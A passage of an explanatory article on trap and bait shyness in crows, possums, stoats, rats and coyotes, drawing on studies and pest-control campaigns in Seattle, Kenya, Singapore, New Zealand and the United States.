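Researchers can't easily rule out that a wild crow saw the original trapping, but an experiment with jackdaws, another corvid, tested social learning more directly. In *Social learning about dangerous people by wild jackdaws* (Lee, Régli and colleagues, 2019), an unfamiliar person appeared near the nests of breeding jackdaws while the birds heard other jackdaws' alarm calls. These birds later reacted more fearfully to that person than a control group did.

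On the Seattle campus, the proportion of crows that scolded the caveman mask rose from 20 per cent after the trapping to 60 per cent five years later, according to Dawn's *Not so bird brained clever crows recognise faces*. Marzluff told Live Science, in *Hitchcockian Crows Spread the Word About Unkind Humans*, that his team had not caught most of the scolding birds. On one walk, 47 of the 53 crows he met scolded the mask.

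Scolding peaked about seven years into the experiment and then gradually declined, according to unpublished data described in The New York Times' *If you think you can hold a grudge, consider the crow* (2024). Accounts differ on when it stopped. *Crows hold grudges against individual humans for up to 17 years* (Falls, 2024) reports a walk with no scolding in September 2023. The New York Times reports that every crow ignored the mask for the first time on a September walk, apparently in 2024, while Science World reports that an occasional bird still scolded that year.

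The crows from the original trapping may have been dying of old age, since American crows live up to about a dozen years. The masked walkers had also stopped trapping and sometimes fed the crows, so the birds had little reason to keep treating the mask as a threat.

All these studies measured scolding or other signs of fear, but did not test whether crows that recognised a trapper were harder to catch or lived longer. Scolding is also an imperfect measure of fear. Marzluff and colleagues found that crows scolded less aggressively where people persecuted them most, perhaps because approaching a person was more dangerous there. Recognising a trapper's face is also little help against a cage left unattended.

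### Learning from a dead crow

A trap or poison may leave a dead crow for others to find. Swift and Marzluff (2015), in *Wild American crows gather around their dead to learn about danger*, tested what crows learn from seeing one. They fed wild crows in the same place each day until the birds came readily. Then a masked volunteer stood two metres from the food. The volunteer either held a stuffed crow posed as if dead or stood beside a stuffed hawk, with or without a dead crow.

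In *Wild American crows use funerals to learn about danger* (Swift, 2015), crows scolded in 95 per cent of 102 tests that paired a masked person with a dead crow, a hawk or both, but in only two of 12 tests with a masked person alone. A week after a single pairing, more than half of the crows scolded the mask or refused food after seeing it, and some still did so after six weeks.

The effect on feeding was weaker. No crow approached the food while a person held a dead crow beside it, but once the person and the stuffed birds had gone, crows returned to the food within two and a half hours in 83 per cent of the tests with a dead crow, a hawk or both. Over the next three days, they approached the food more slowly than before. The delay was barely statistically significant when the masked person stayed away, and clearer when the person returned each day.

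Pigeons seemed much less concerned by their dead. In four of six tests, they fed in front of a person holding a dead pigeon. Crows scolded a person holding a dead pigeon in only two of five tests.

Ravens may remember such a threat for years. Blum, Fitch and Bugnyar (2020), in *Rapid Learning and Long-Term Memory for Dangerous Humans in Ravens (Corvus corax)*, studied captive birds using a method similar to the Seattle one. According to The New York Times, someone in a mask carried a dead raven past an aviary, and the ravens were still scolding that mask when the experiment ended four years later.

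In Swift's tests, crows became wary of a place and a person. The tests did not show whether the crows would refuse the same food elsewhere, as a bait-shy rat might.

### Which crows enter traps

Many corvids are wary of unfamiliar objects even if they have never seen a trap. In *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, Miller, Lambert and colleagues (2022) tested 241 birds from ten species by putting something new beside their usual food. The birds took longer to touch the food than when it was alone. A new object delayed them more than a new food did, much as rats are often warier of a new container than of new food. Some individuals were consistently more cautious than others. On average, the birds approached sooner in the third round of tests than in the first two, even though the new items changed.

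Trapping records suggest that young crows are easier to catch than adults. In Ikeda, on the Japanese island of Hokkaido, people caught more than 3,000 crows in cage traps between 1987 and 1990. *Season changes in the number and age composition of crows* (Tamada and Fukamatsu, 1992) reports the ages of 951 of those caught between July and December 1987. Juveniles made up 82.4 per cent of the 564 carrion crows and 97.2 per cent of the 387 jungle crows.

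The abundance of young crows after the breeding season is unlikely to explain these figures on its own. If the traps had caught a representative sample, each pair of adult carrion crows would have needed more than nine surviving young, and each pair of jungle crows about 69. Adults must have been less likely than young crows to enter the traps. Experience is one possible reason. Another is that young crows disperse in July and may come across more traps, while food shortages late in the year may make them more willing to enter. Catches were lowest in May and June and highest in November and December.

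Kövér, Tóth and colleagues tested several kinds of trap on a university campus in Debrecen, Hungary (*Corvid control in urban environments*, 2018). They caught 23 hooded crows, and all 16 whose age they could determine were juveniles. Adults may have been warier, but most of the crows near the traps were juveniles anyway. The same traps caught 20 adult rooks and 11 young ones, so adult corvids do not always avoid traps.

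Kövér and colleagues released the birds after marking them, which made it possible to see whether they would return. The study's abstract states that no bird entered the same type of trap twice, but its own table shows otherwise. Only six birds were caught again, and their records were as follows:

| Bird | First caught in | Later caught in |
|---|---|---|
| Hooded crow 1 | Larsen trap | Ladder trap, 5 times |
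| Hooded crow 5 | Ladder trap | Ladder trap once, Larsen trap once |
| Hooded crow 7 | Ladder trap | Larsen trap, 3 times |
| Rook 3 | Ladder trap | Larsen trap once |
| Rook 9 | Larsen trap | Ladder trap 4 times, Larsen trap 4 times |
| Rook 15 | Ladder trap | Larsen trap once, Swedish trap once |

A ladder trap is a large cage that birds enter through gaps in the roof, while Larsen and Swedish traps are smaller cages with doors that close when a bird lands on a perch. Four of the six birds never returned to the type of trap that first caught them, which might be a sign of trap shyness, but two of those four repeatedly entered a second type. The traps contained food and the researchers released the birds, so some may have learned that the food was worth being caught for.

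Officials in Singapore rely heavily on ladder traps to control house crows. Yong, Soh and colleagues (2024), in *Trapping efficacy of invasive crows is affected by environmental factors*, analysed 170 trapping operations there. Traps were less likely to catch any crows if people had recently trapped nearby. The analysis accounted for crow density, so a shortage of crows is not an obvious explanation. The survivors may have learned to avoid traps, or the earlier traps may have removed the boldest birds.

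Yong and colleagues recommend leaving more time and distance between operations. They also found that traps caught fewer crows where people often fed birds, probably because the crows had plenty of other food, as Hampshire's rats did.

### Using a crow's territory against it

Trappers can get around some of this caution by using a live crow as a decoy. *Hints for using Larsen traps*, from the British charity the Game & Wildlife Conservation Trust, describes the method used during the breeding season. The trapper puts a caged crow inside another pair's territory, and the pair try to drive the intruder away. When one of them lands on a perch above an open compartment, the perch gives way and a door springs shut behind it.

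In a 1989 experiment by the Trust, traps with decoys were 15 times as efficient as traps without them at catching crows, and ten times as efficient at catching magpies. Only a bird defending a territory has reason to attack the decoy as an intruder. Kövér and colleagues trapped in autumn and winter, when the crows were not defending territories, and saw no difference in the number of corvids near traps with and without decoys, but they did not systematically test whether decoys increased the catch.

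The Trust says some territorial crows still "dance around" a trap without landing on it, perhaps because something has frightened them before. It recommends moving the trap deeper into the territory or raising it on a bale to provoke them further.

The Trust also warns that a crow may become very shy of traps after seeing a person remove its partner from one and kill it. It therefore advises trappers to leave the first bird in the trap for the rest of the day. The captured bird keeps quarrelling with the decoy through the wire, and its partner often joins in and gets caught in another compartment. A partner that has not entered by nightfall probably never will. This advice comes from trappers' experience, not from an experiment comparing birds that had and had not seen a partner killed.

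After trappers remove a pair of crows, others that have no territory usually soon take over the empty one, so trapping has to continue through spring and early summer.

### Poisoning Kenya's house crows

House crows reached East Africa in 1891, when people brought them to Zanzibar to eat waste. On the Kenyan coast, they now kill native birds, damage crops and bother tourists. The current campaign against them uses an American poison called DRC-1339, or Starlicide, according to the environmental news site Mongabay.

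Field workers prebait each site for 10 to 14 days. They then offer poisoned meat, count the crows that eat it and chase away other animals. The poison kills in 3 to 80 hours. The next day, a team visits the roosts to collect the dead.

This method gives crows few of the warnings they responded to in Seattle. The person at the site has brought food for up to two weeks without harming them, and many crows probably die at a roost, away from the bait. The poison's delayed effect should also hinder bait shyness, as it does in rats. However, a crow that survives a small dose could still learn to refuse the bait if its symptoms begin within a few hours.

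Kinoti and Jackson's *Crows No More! Project Annual report, 2025* records 100,467 crows as killed between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. Workers counted the crows they saw taking the bait and assumed they had died. Kinoti and Jackson believe that workers missed many birds and that the true total was probably above 120,000. However, some crows may have survived or been counted twice.

The table compares the counts with estimates of how many crows each place had at the start:

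| Place | Poisoning began | Estimated crows at the start | Counted as killed by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malindi | July 2024 | 33,000 | 30,142 |
| Watamu | July 2024 | 12,000 | 16,809 |
| Kilifi | August 2024 | 19,000 (town only) | 31,381 |
| Vipingo | August 2024 | 5,000 (one roost) | 16,247 |
| Mombasa | November 2025 | 100,000 | 826 |
| South Coast | November 2025 | 150,000 | 224 |

In three places, workers counted more kills than the estimated starting population. Crows may still have remained, because the estimates for Kilifi and Vipingo covered only part of the area and crows continued to breed and move between places. Repeated roost counts would measure the decline better. Photographs of a site near Vipingo where a slaughterhouse dries animal skins suggest some local success. They show many crows in early 2025, and kites and vultures but no crows in January 2026.

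The campaign then grew. *Expert calls for action as Indian crows invade Nairobi* (Koech, 2026) reports that the Kenya Wildlife Service and its partners poisoned more than 140,000 crows on the coast between January and April 2026.

The wildlife biologist Winnie Kiiru told Koech that crows quickly develop bait shyness when they see others die after eating a bait, and she blamed this for mainland Tanzania's difficulties in controlling crows. This would be social learning, whereas a rat becomes bait-shy after falling ill itself. Swift's experiments make it plausible that crows would avoid a place where they had seen a dead crow, but Koech's article gives no evidence that flocks have learned to refuse the poisoned bait.

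The Kenyan counts do not settle whether crows learn to refuse the bait. At Watamu, workers counted 1,912 kills in 2024 and 14,897 in 2025, so many crows were still taking the bait in the second year. But the campaign has changed locations often, with 1,851 poisonings at 833 sites, an average of about two per site. Teams also moved out of towns to places where crows spend the day feeding. A clearer test would be to poison the same sites repeatedly and record how many of the crows present refuse the bait.

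### Why Kenya's crows came back

An earlier campaign had nearly cleared some of the same towns. By 2005, Watamu had only five crows and Malindi had 25 to 30. About three years later, Kenya's regulators stopped imports of Starlicide. By early 2024, there were more than 12,000 crows in Watamu and 31,000 in Malindi.

For five crows to become 12,000 in 19 years, the population would have to grow by about 50 per cent a year. Some crows probably arrived from elsewhere, so the local birds need not have bred that fast. The earlier campaign had not eradicated the crows, and the survivors and newcomers could multiply once people lost access to the poison. The five crows left in Watamu may have been unusually wary, but nobody seems to have tested this, and wariness isn't needed to explain the recovery.

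Erick Kinoti, who coordinates the project, told Mongabay that its biggest challenge was poor waste disposal, because household waste gave crows plenty of food and helped them breed quickly. Scattered waste can also make crows harder to poison. When Malindi's main landfill closed for six months, people dumped rubbish all over the area and the crows spread out. After the landfill reopened, they gathered there again and became easier to target.

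Crows from untreated areas can replace those that people kill. Kinoti and Jackson warn that crows from Mombasa could spread to towns on either side unless the campaign also reduces the city's large crow population. That work depends on money as well as poison, and in 2025 the main programme, which relied on donations, spent about 46,000 Kenyan shillings a month more than it raised.

Zanzibar shows that long-term control is possible. According to Kiiru, trapping and Starlicide reduced its house crow population by 95 per cent over two decades. In Kenya, however, the crows have reached Nairobi. In July 2026, conservationists confirmed sightings of about five near the City Stadium, as many as Watamu had in 2005. Kiiru called for immediate action while there were still only a few.

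### Traps and guns in Singapore

Singapore had long used trained shooters to control house crows, but suspended the shooting in 2020 because of the risk to people after pellets hit nearby homes. Masilamany (2026), in *Singapore battles crow menace*, reports that complaints about crows then rose from nearly 5,000 in 2020 to about 15,000 in 2025, and reported attacks rose from just over 460 to more than 2,000.

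The National Parks Board (NParks) removed nearly 9,000 crow nests in 2025, up from just over 600 in 2021. Over the same period, the number of crows it trapped and removed rose from about 1,800 a year to more than 13,000. Masilamany attributes the crow population's continued growth partly to trap shyness. Traps still worked on many crows, but the larger catch could reflect more traps or a larger population. Without knowing how many traps NParks used each year, it is impossible to tell whether individual crows became harder to catch.

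By September 2025, Singapore's Ministry of National Development (2025) was working with the police to bring back shooting crows, alongside trapping, nest removal and action against people who fed birds illegally. NParks resumed shooting in March 2026, with cordons and new safety rules. *Over 500 crows culled since March* (Chin, 2026) reports that NParks had killed more than 500 crows by mid-July. This is roughly 125 a month, compared with more than 1,000 a month removed by trapping in 2025.

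NParks planned to extend the shooting to more districts, according to CNA's *NParks to expand crow shooting operations to more districts* (2026). The shooting was still under way in October, when gunfire drew a crowd at Aljunied station, according to AsiaOne's *Crowd gathers in Aljunied after gunshots heard, discovers crow culling operation* (2026).

The return of shooting also revived a public debate about killing wildlife, according to Mongabay's *Singapore made a crow-friendly city. Now it wants to shoot them* (2026). Some opponents may have interfered with the trapping. In November 2026, prosecutors charged two women, aged 60 and 74, with disrupting crow control in separate incidents. CNA's *Two women charged with disrupting NParks' crow trapping* (2026) reports that they allegedly dismantled traps or used cardboard to keep crows out.

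## The last possums, stoats and rats in New Zealand

Kenya and Singapore want to reduce their crow populations, whereas New Zealand aims to eradicate rats, possums and mustelids (stoats, ferrets and weasels) by 2050. Prime Minister John Key announced the goal in 2016, and in November 2025 the government added feral cats, the first change to the list, according to 1News' *'Stone cold killer' feral cats added to Predator Free 2050 strategy* (2025). The target species were all introduced to New Zealand and kill native wildlife.

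Existing traps and poisons can kill most of the target animals in a forest, but on the mainland they nearly always leave a few alive. Much of the country's pest research now focuses on these survivors.

### What the last few per cent cost

When a NZ$7.5 million research programme on surviving pests began, the NZ Herald reported that killing 95 per cent of the pests in an area cost an estimated $20 to $30 per hectare, while killing all of them could cost more than $400. On these figures, each animal in the last 5 per cent costs over 200 times as much to kill as each of the others. Clearing Rangitoto and Motutapu, two islands near Auckland, cost as much as $1,200 per hectare.

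The Department of Conservation spent almost $500,000 to kill one stoat that threatened kākāpō and the chicks of little spotted kiwi on Chalky Island in Fiordland, according to Predator Free NZ's *Stoat personalities*. Trail cameras filmed the stoat inspecting traps but never going in.

Scarcity explains more of the extra effort needed to trap the last animals than wariness does. Johnstone and colleagues set 109 kill traps on 120 hectares of a forest reserve and removed over 95 per cent of the possums. Killing a possum took 12 trap nights (one trap set for one night) at the start and 560 after 20 weeks, about 47 times as many. With a twentieth of the possums left, each trap would get roughly a twentieth of the visits even if the survivors were no warier, so scarcity alone would multiply the effort by about 20. The chance that a possum would die when it encountered a trap also fell by 59 per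 cent, which multiplies the effort by about 2.4. Together these give a 49-fold increase, close to the actual one.

Leaving the survivors alone is expensive too, because they have plenty of food and breed quickly. The Department of Conservation had to spread the poison 1080 again in parts of Kahurangi National Park after pest numbers recovered. Almost all adult female stoats are pregnant throughout the year, so a few that avoid the traps can repopulate an area.

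Managers don't agree on when to stop chasing the last rats. Predator Free 2050 Limited's *Rat Eradication Technical Workshop* (2025) records specialists asking whether a $5 million operation has failed if it needs another $1 million to finish, and when the remaining rats are so unlikely to breed that it is reasonable to stop.

### Which stoats avoid traps

*Personality, sex and capture biases* (Johnstone, Price and Garvey, 2024) tested whether temperament affected the chance of entering a trap in 28 wild stoats, 13 males and 15 females. To measure temperament, researchers filmed each stoat in an arena with brightly lit areas, which stoats treat as risky, and put unfamiliar objects such as a toy car and a tennis ball in its cage. They also had a person walk past talking, then timed how long the stoat took to come out again.

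Over 81 nights, the stoats encountered three kinds of trap, which the team had disabled so that a stoat could set them off without harm. One was a wooden box with mesh at the front and back, another an enclosed tunnel, and the third required the stoat to put its head up inside.

The box trap worked best, with about three in four stoats triggering it at their first encounter. The head-up trap generally did worst, and no single trap would have caught all 28 stoats. Shyer, less active and less exploratory stoats took longer to trigger the traps and were less likely to trigger them at all. The box and tunnel traps tended to catch stoats of opposite temperaments, which is a reason to use both.

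Female stoats were harder to catch than males, and shy females were the hardest of all. Trappers in the field also catch more males, possibly because males roam further and so come across more traps. But the researchers gave every stoat in this experiment access to the traps, so roaming can't explain the difference here.

Stoats that encountered a trap without triggering it were quite likely to avoid all traps afterwards, according to Scimex's *Shy stoats avoid tripping traps*. Shyness could explain this without any learning, because a stoat shy enough to refuse one trap would probably have refused the next one anyway. The paper's abstract is more cautious, and mentions lasting avoidance only as a possibility that would be a considerable problem.

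The researchers got all 28 stoats by trapping, so they suspect that wild populations include shyer stoats than any they tested. Capture may also have made some of the 28 warier.

### What ship rats will and won't enter

Ship rats show a similar reluctance to enter enclosed devices. In studies presented at the 2025 workshop, over 90 per cent took loose bait overnight, and 75 per cent interacted with the DOC 200, a common kill trap. Only 20 per cent interacted with traps they had to put their heads into, and 10 per cent with bait stations. Most of the rats that ignored the bait stations would probably have eaten the same bait off the ground.

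The workshop attributed this mainly to neophobia. Rats interacted more with wooden devices than with plastic or metal ones. The smell of a male rat was the best lure for overcoming their caution, followed by the smell of a mouse. Used rat bedding had seemed promising in some British eradications of Norway rats, but when a team on Waiheke, an inhabited island near Auckland, put it in half of its stations, rats interacted with those stations no more often than with the others.

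Waiheke was also the site of a trial that used traps without poison, partly because residents were concerned about toxins. Despite much effort, the trial did not get rid of the rats. The team trapped about 20 rats per hectare, more than it had expected, and found both ship rats and Norway rats breeding all year. The traps could have killed most of the rats they attracted and still not killed rats as fast as they bred, so the failure doesn't show that the remaining rats were unusually wary.

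One workshop participant concluded that trapping alone can clear small areas but not whole landscapes. Using a mix of devices helped people eradicate rats from Wellington's Miramar Peninsula, according to Predator Free NZ's *All rats aren't the same*.

### The last possum in Canterbury

In a small forest reserve in Canterbury, scientists helped a community group set up possum traps, most of which went off when an animal put its head inside. The group caught dozens of possums in seven months, which Graham Hickling, one of the scientists, estimated was 95 per cent of the population. Trail cameras showed the remaining possums sniffing the traps and climbing over them without putting their heads in.

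As Hess describes, the researchers wondered whether a strong enough reward could overcome this caution. Food makes the brain release dopamine, which encourages an animal to look for more, and some drugs act on the same system. The team gave captive possums and ship rats bait containing dexamfetamine (an amphetamine), oxycodone (an opioid painkiller) or varenicline (a quit-smoking drug). All three made the animals less interested in rewards. The doses may have been wrong or the trials too short, and captive animals are hard to test.

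The researchers then tried Oreo biscuits, for their sugar and fat. The shops happened to have a limited edition flavoured with chocolate, which ship rats like, and cinnamon, which possums like. In the nine days before the biscuits, the traps caught one possum. After the researchers laid a trail of biscuits leading into a trap, they caught 15 possums in 20 days, nearly seven times the earlier daily rate.

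By day 30 the cameras were recording only one possum. It ate the biscuits around the trap but would not put its head inside for more. The researchers added a more open trap that did not require this, and caught the possum two nights later. Better bait would probably not have helped, since the possum was already eating the biscuits.

This early trial had no comparison area, so something other than the biscuits may have contributed to the larger catch. Some of the possums may also have been newcomers. If the trial took place in the same reserve, 16 possums are too many to be the last 5 per cent of a population from which trappers had removed only dozens.

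### One rat on an empty island

An animal can be hard to catch even if it has entered a trap before. In November 2004, researchers caught an adult male Norway rat on Pakihi, an island with many rats, in a live trap baited with chocolate paste. They fitted him with a radio collar and released him on Motuhoropapa, a 9.5-hectare island with no other rats. Norway rats had reinvaded Motuhoropapa's island group six times between 1981 and 2002, and the team wanted to know whether standard methods would catch a single new arrival.

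The *Supplementary Methods* to Russell and colleagues (2005) describe how they tried to catch the rat. After 26 days, they set up 15 stations across the area he was using. Each had a snap trap with peanut butter, a wax tag to record tooth marks and a tunnel with an inked card to record footprints. Radio tracking showed that the rat stayed near the stations every night. The team ran the stations for eight nights, and for the last three they added five traps around his den, baited with salmon and salami. Neither the traps nor dogs trained to find rodents succeeded.

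The rat's radio signal disappeared after ten weeks. Droppings that matched his DNA then turned up on Otata, an island across 400 metres of open water, according to Scoop's *Rodent Gives Conservationists Slip for Four Months*. The team hid traps under leaves there, baited some with fish and bird meat, and put out poison. They caught the rat 18 weeks after releasing him.

Being caught on Pakihi may have taught this rat to avoid traps. He may also have had less reason to enter one on an island with plenty of food and no competitors. He was probably an extreme case. In *Testing island biosecurity systems for invasive rats*, Russell, Beaven and colleagues (2008) describe releasing more male Norway rats one at a time on rat-free islands. They caught half within two weeks, although some required a change of method.

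### Temperament, learning or inheritance

The last animals are so hard to catch perhaps because they were always cautious, learned caution from a near miss, or inherited it from earlier survivors. The evidence that they were always cautious is strongest for traps, and the evidence that they learned caution is strongest for poison.

Differences in temperament can leave a wary remnant of possums even if none of them learns to avoid traps. Suppose two reserves have 100 possums each. In the first, every possum has a 30 per cent chance of being trapped in any week. In the second, half are bold and have a 59 per cent chance, while the other half are shy and have a 1 per cent chance. Trappers would expect to catch 30 possums in the first week in either reserve. After 20 weeks, the first would probably have none left, while the second would have about 41, nearly all of them shy.

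Real possums may be closer to the second reserve. *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control* fitted a mathematical model to Johnstone, Garvey and Hickling's trap catches. In the best-fitting model, most possums were either very likely or very unlikely to enter a trap they encountered. But the model assumed that each possum's shyness never changed, so it didn't test whether some had become shy during the trapping.

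The same team's tests in pens provide better evidence that temperament matters. Bolder and more active possums were more likely to trigger devices they had never encountered, so a bad experience with those particular devices can't explain the difference.

Poison produces a different kind of survivor. In *Don't be shy*, Garvey, Hickling and colleagues studied possums around an aerial drop of 1080 poison at Franz Josef, on the South Island's west coast. They trapped 128 possums before the drop and released 43 of them, 24 with radio collars. Eight of the collared possums survived. The team recaptured seven of them, caught eight other survivors and tested how they behaved.

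The researchers concluded that the possums had survived mainly because sublethal poisoning made them bait-shy. The survivors had not simply failed to find the poison, and there was no evidence that they could detect the 1080. They also did not seem to find the bait frightening, and all 85 possums offered RS5, a type of bait pellet, were willing to eat it. The survivors kept avoiding the bait that had made them bait-shy, but when the team switched to a different one, all but one died. Possums wary of food in general should have refused the new bait as well.

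Garvey and colleagues therefore describe two types of survivor. Those that survive trapping are extremely shy and treat traps and bait stations as dangerous. Those that survive baiting are less active, exploratory and dominant, but are not afraid of bait. Large possums and young males also seemed more likely to survive the poison. Large possums need a bigger dose to kill them, so their survival fits the sublethal poisoning explanation.

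There is much less evidence that inherited caution is spreading. Rats from places where people had used bait stations were shyer and less willing to engage with devices than rats from places where they hadn't, according to Manaaki Whenua – Landcare Research's *Using animal behaviour to eliminate the last survivors and achieve predator freedom*. Selection would produce this difference, but the rats could also have learned caution from their own experience or from one another. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to raise the offspring of both groups in the same conditions and compare them. Possums can learn to solve a puzzle by watching another possum in the next pen, so they might also learn about traps from one another, but nobody seems to have shown that they do.

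Vattiato (2021), in *Modelling individual heterogeneity in behaviour for wildlife management and conservation*, simulated what would happen if young possums did inherit trap shyness. In the worst case, where most possums were shy initially and every newborn was as shy as its parent, trapping reduced the population at first, but it grew again as shy young replaced the trapped possums. Inheritance made little difference to whether trapping eradicated the population, but when trapping failed, many more possums remained if shyness was inherited. The largest surviving populations exceeded 500. Vattiato calls possums with inherited shyness "super-pests", but the simulation is not evidence that New Zealand has any.

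### Why untrappable animals are hard to study

Researchers usually have to catch an animal before they can test its temperament. Hickling calls this a paradox: "you can't study untrappable animals in captivity because you can't catch them." Even the possums that Johnstone and colleagues tested at the end of their trapping had entered a live trap, so the shyest possums may be missing from the results.

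In the field, researchers often can't tell whether an animal survived a control operation or arrived later. Survivors and newcomers may need different treatment, because a newcomer might enter a trap that a survivor would avoid. Specialists at the 2025 workshop listed this as an unanswered question.

Shy animals also make it hard to know when an eradication has succeeded. In another of Vattiato's simulations, if all the animals were equally easy to trap, about 200 nights without a catch were enough to be 95 per cent certain that none remained. If some were much shyer than others, even 1,000 nights were not enough.

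### Cameras, lures and a new stoat bait

Cameras can record animals that never enter a trap. The Department of Conservation has funded a thermal camera that uses AI to identify predators and alert staff. Zero Invasive Predators, a research company, is training AI to tell rat species apart. But cameras are expensive to use over large areas, and Wellington's project has about one per hectare. Detection dogs are another option, but on Australia's Lord Howe Island they were only 75 to 85 per cent accurate at finding rats and had particular trouble with ship rats in trees.

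AI may also make it practical to use traps that are more open. A narrow entrance helps keep native birds out, but it also discourages shy predators. The Department of Conservation's *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation* describes an open trap that goes off only when its AI recognises a rat, mouse, possum or mustelid. Another, the high interaction rate trap, works with the thermal camera and is meant for animals that avoid other devices. The department gives no catch figures for either, so it isn't clear how much they help catch the last few animals.

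A stoat that had avoided capture for months entered a trap with a new lure that played the sounds of baby stoats. This result comes from only one animal, but another new lure, which imitated the smell of ferrets, doubled the number of stoats caught in three large conservation programmes.

Using several lures at once may help more than changing them later. The possum model that found two extreme groups also simulated eight months of trapping, starting with about 156 possums. The median number of survivors was 50 with one lure, 21 with two equally attractive lures throughout, and seven when the second lure was twice as attractive as the first. These are best-case results, because the model assumed that a possum's reaction to one lure did not affect its reaction to the other. A possum that is afraid of the trap itself would probably ignore both.

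The most promising recent development in stoat control is a meat sausage containing the poison PAPP. *New stoat bait a 30-year journey for predator-free scientist* (frainger, 2026) reports that staff dropped one bait per hectare from the air in a part of Fiordland with many stoats, and afterwards could not detect any. Stoats can eat the sausage without entering anything, which avoids the main problem with traps. But a few stoats may have escaped detection, and any that ate too little to die could learn to refuse the bait. The bait still needs official approval, and Elaine Murphy, the scientist who led the work, hopes it will be widely available within two to three years.

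## Wolves and coyotes under the same traps and poisons

New Zealand is still trying to remove its last possums and stoats, but Americans had killed off grey wolves in nearly all of the lower 48 states by the mid-twentieth century, even though wolves had a reputation for being very hard to trap. Coyotes, the wolf's smaller relatives, faced the same traps and poisons and later some new ones, yet they spread from western and central North America to both coasts.

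### The two campaigns

English colonists were paying bounties for dead wolves by the 1630s. In the nineteenth century, hunters on the plains laced the carcasses of bison and other animals with strychnine and collected the wolves that died after feeding on them. Montana paid bounties on more than 80,000 wolves between 1883 and 1918, although some claims were probably fraudulent or for coyotes. From 1915, Congress funded federal hunters, who used steel traps, strychnine and guns, and dug pups out of dens. In Yellowstone National Park, people killed at least 136 wolves between 1914 and 1926. By the 1960s, the only grey wolves known to breed in the lower 48 states were several hundred in northern Minnesota and a couple of dozen on Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior.

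Federal hunters used these methods on coyotes too. In the 1930s and 1940s they added the poison 1080 and a baited device that fires cyanide into the mouth of an animal that pulls on it. Most wolves were gone by then, so coyotes survived a wider range of poisons than wolves faced. In 1972 the government restricted the poisoning of predators, and control has since concentrated on places where coyotes kill livestock.

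The federal programme Wildlife Services still kills coyotes on a large scale. It killed 61,266 in 2025, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *"Cyanide Bombs" Killed Dramatically Less Wildlife in 2025, Data Shows* (2026). The stated reason is damage to farming. *USDA Wildlife Services Posts Fiscal Year 2021 Data on Management Actions*, from APHIS, the agency that runs the programme, cites livestock producers' reports that coyotes kill more than 300,000 cattle, sheep and goats a year.

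Cyanide is now a minor method of killing coyotes. The M-44, the current version of the device, killed 4,462 coyotes in 2024, according to Predator Defense's *2024 USDA Wildlife Services M-44 Kills*, but only 202 animals of all species in 2025. The Bureau of Land Management banned M-44s on its land in 2024 and lifted the ban in 2026.

Wildlife Services shoots most of the coyotes it kills, and being wary of traps does not protect a coyote from being shot. Project Coyote's *Wildlife Services 2023 Killing Report* (2024) lists 34,080 shot from aircraft in 2023, 11,301 caught in neck snares, 10,529 shot in other ways, 6,148 poisoned with M-44s and 4,778 trapped.

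### Which coyotes get caught

*Relative Vulnerability of Coyotes to Removal Methods on a Northern California Ranch* (Sacks, Blejwas and Jaeger, 1999) describes a sheep research station where people had been killing coyotes for decades. Over nearly five years, researchers and federal trappers caught or killed 94 coyotes, catching some of them several times. The most successful trapper needed about 140 trap nights per coyote, roughly ten times as many as trappers needed in a southern Texas population that had never learned about traps. The Texas coyotes lived at almost twice the density, but that would explain less than a twofold difference. Differences between the trappers and their lures may explain some of the rest.

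Among radio-collared coyotes, juveniles were the most likely to be recaptured in traps or snares, followed by yearlings and then adults. M-44s were even more selective for young animals. During routine control, traps and snares removed 13 coyotes, five of them adults, while M-44s killed 14, none of them adults.

An M-44 works only if a coyote chooses to pull on it, so coyotes may easily learn to avoid it. Nobody had used M-44s on the ranch during the previous year, so the young coyotes had never encountered one, but the adults could have. Several pups died at M-44s near dens, where other coyotes might have watched. In the Texas population, which had no history of lethal control, M-44s and traps caught similar proportions of young and old coyotes. This suggests that adults avoid M-44s because of experience, not simply because of age.

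Even the ranch's juveniles were hard to trap. Sacks and colleagues suspected that the young coyotes had learned caution from their parents, though they could also have inherited it. The team tried to catch the mates of collared coyotes by setting traps where those animals had left tracks or droppings. The coyotes ignored the traps, dug them up or defecated on them.

Other evidence indicates that experience changes how coyotes behave. In *Coyotes in the Southwest*, a 1995 symposium volume edited by Rollins, Richardson and colleagues, William Andelt lists strychnine baits, traps and poisoned bait stations among the things coyotes have learned to avoid. Coyotes that researchers had trapped and released avoided scented survey points afterward. Coyotes also become less active by day where people hunt them.

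Coyotes may also be harder to catch on their own ground, but this is less clear. Sacks and colleagues mapped each resident's core area, where it spent 65 per cent of its time. Only nine of 27 captures in traps and 13 of 30 in snares happened inside a core. A snare is a wire loop that catches a passing animal, so curiosity about bait can't explain the snare captures. The researchers thought coyotes probably noticed small disturbances in places they knew well.

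Wilson, Young and Shivik (2011), in *Coyote Capture Vulnerability Relative to Space Use and Trap Density*, offer a simpler explanation for this pattern. They caught 18 of 24 resident coyotes in Texas outside their cores, but only seven of the 24 had any traps in their core on the night of capture. Six of those seven were caught inside it, and the seventh was caught 31 metres from its edge. Trap locations predicted captures much better than where the coyotes spent their time did.

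This is a serious objection to the earlier studies, most of which had not checked how many traps each coyote had in its core. It is weaker against the California study, where the team set 1,427 traps and snares on about 22 square kilometres. The Texas study was also done partly on a refuge where earlier researchers had described the coyotes as unexploited, so those coyotes may have had little reason to fear traps. Whether coyotes avoid traps in their home areas may depend on a history of trapping.

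In tests, captive coyotes strongly avoided new objects in familiar places but reacted to new smells in much the same way wherever they were. Trappers bury their traps and add a scented lure, so a coyote may notice an interesting smell but no new object.

The evidence on social rank is also mixed. Among captive coyotes a few months old, dominant animals were warier of new things than subordinates were. In a camera study that Wilson and colleagues cite, dominant wild coyotes were less likely to be photographed. Yet about 80 per cent of the coyotes that Wilson's team trapped appeared to be dominant in their groups.

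In California, breeding coyotes were hardest to catch from September to March, which includes most of the lambing season. Breeding pairs kill most of the sheep, so trapping mainly removed the coyotes that did the least harm. In spring and summer, breeders took more risks to feed and defend their pups, and hunters could lure them by imitating howls.

### Stories about cunning wolves

No comparable experiments exist from the campaign against wolves, only stories. The best known, in Ernest Thompson Seton's *Wild Animals I Have Known* (1898), is about a New Mexico wolf called Lobo that uncovered traps and piled up poisoned baits without eating them. Seton caught him in 1894 by killing his mate and using her scent. The Custer Wolf of South Dakota reportedly evaded hunters for years before a federal hunter killed him in 1920.

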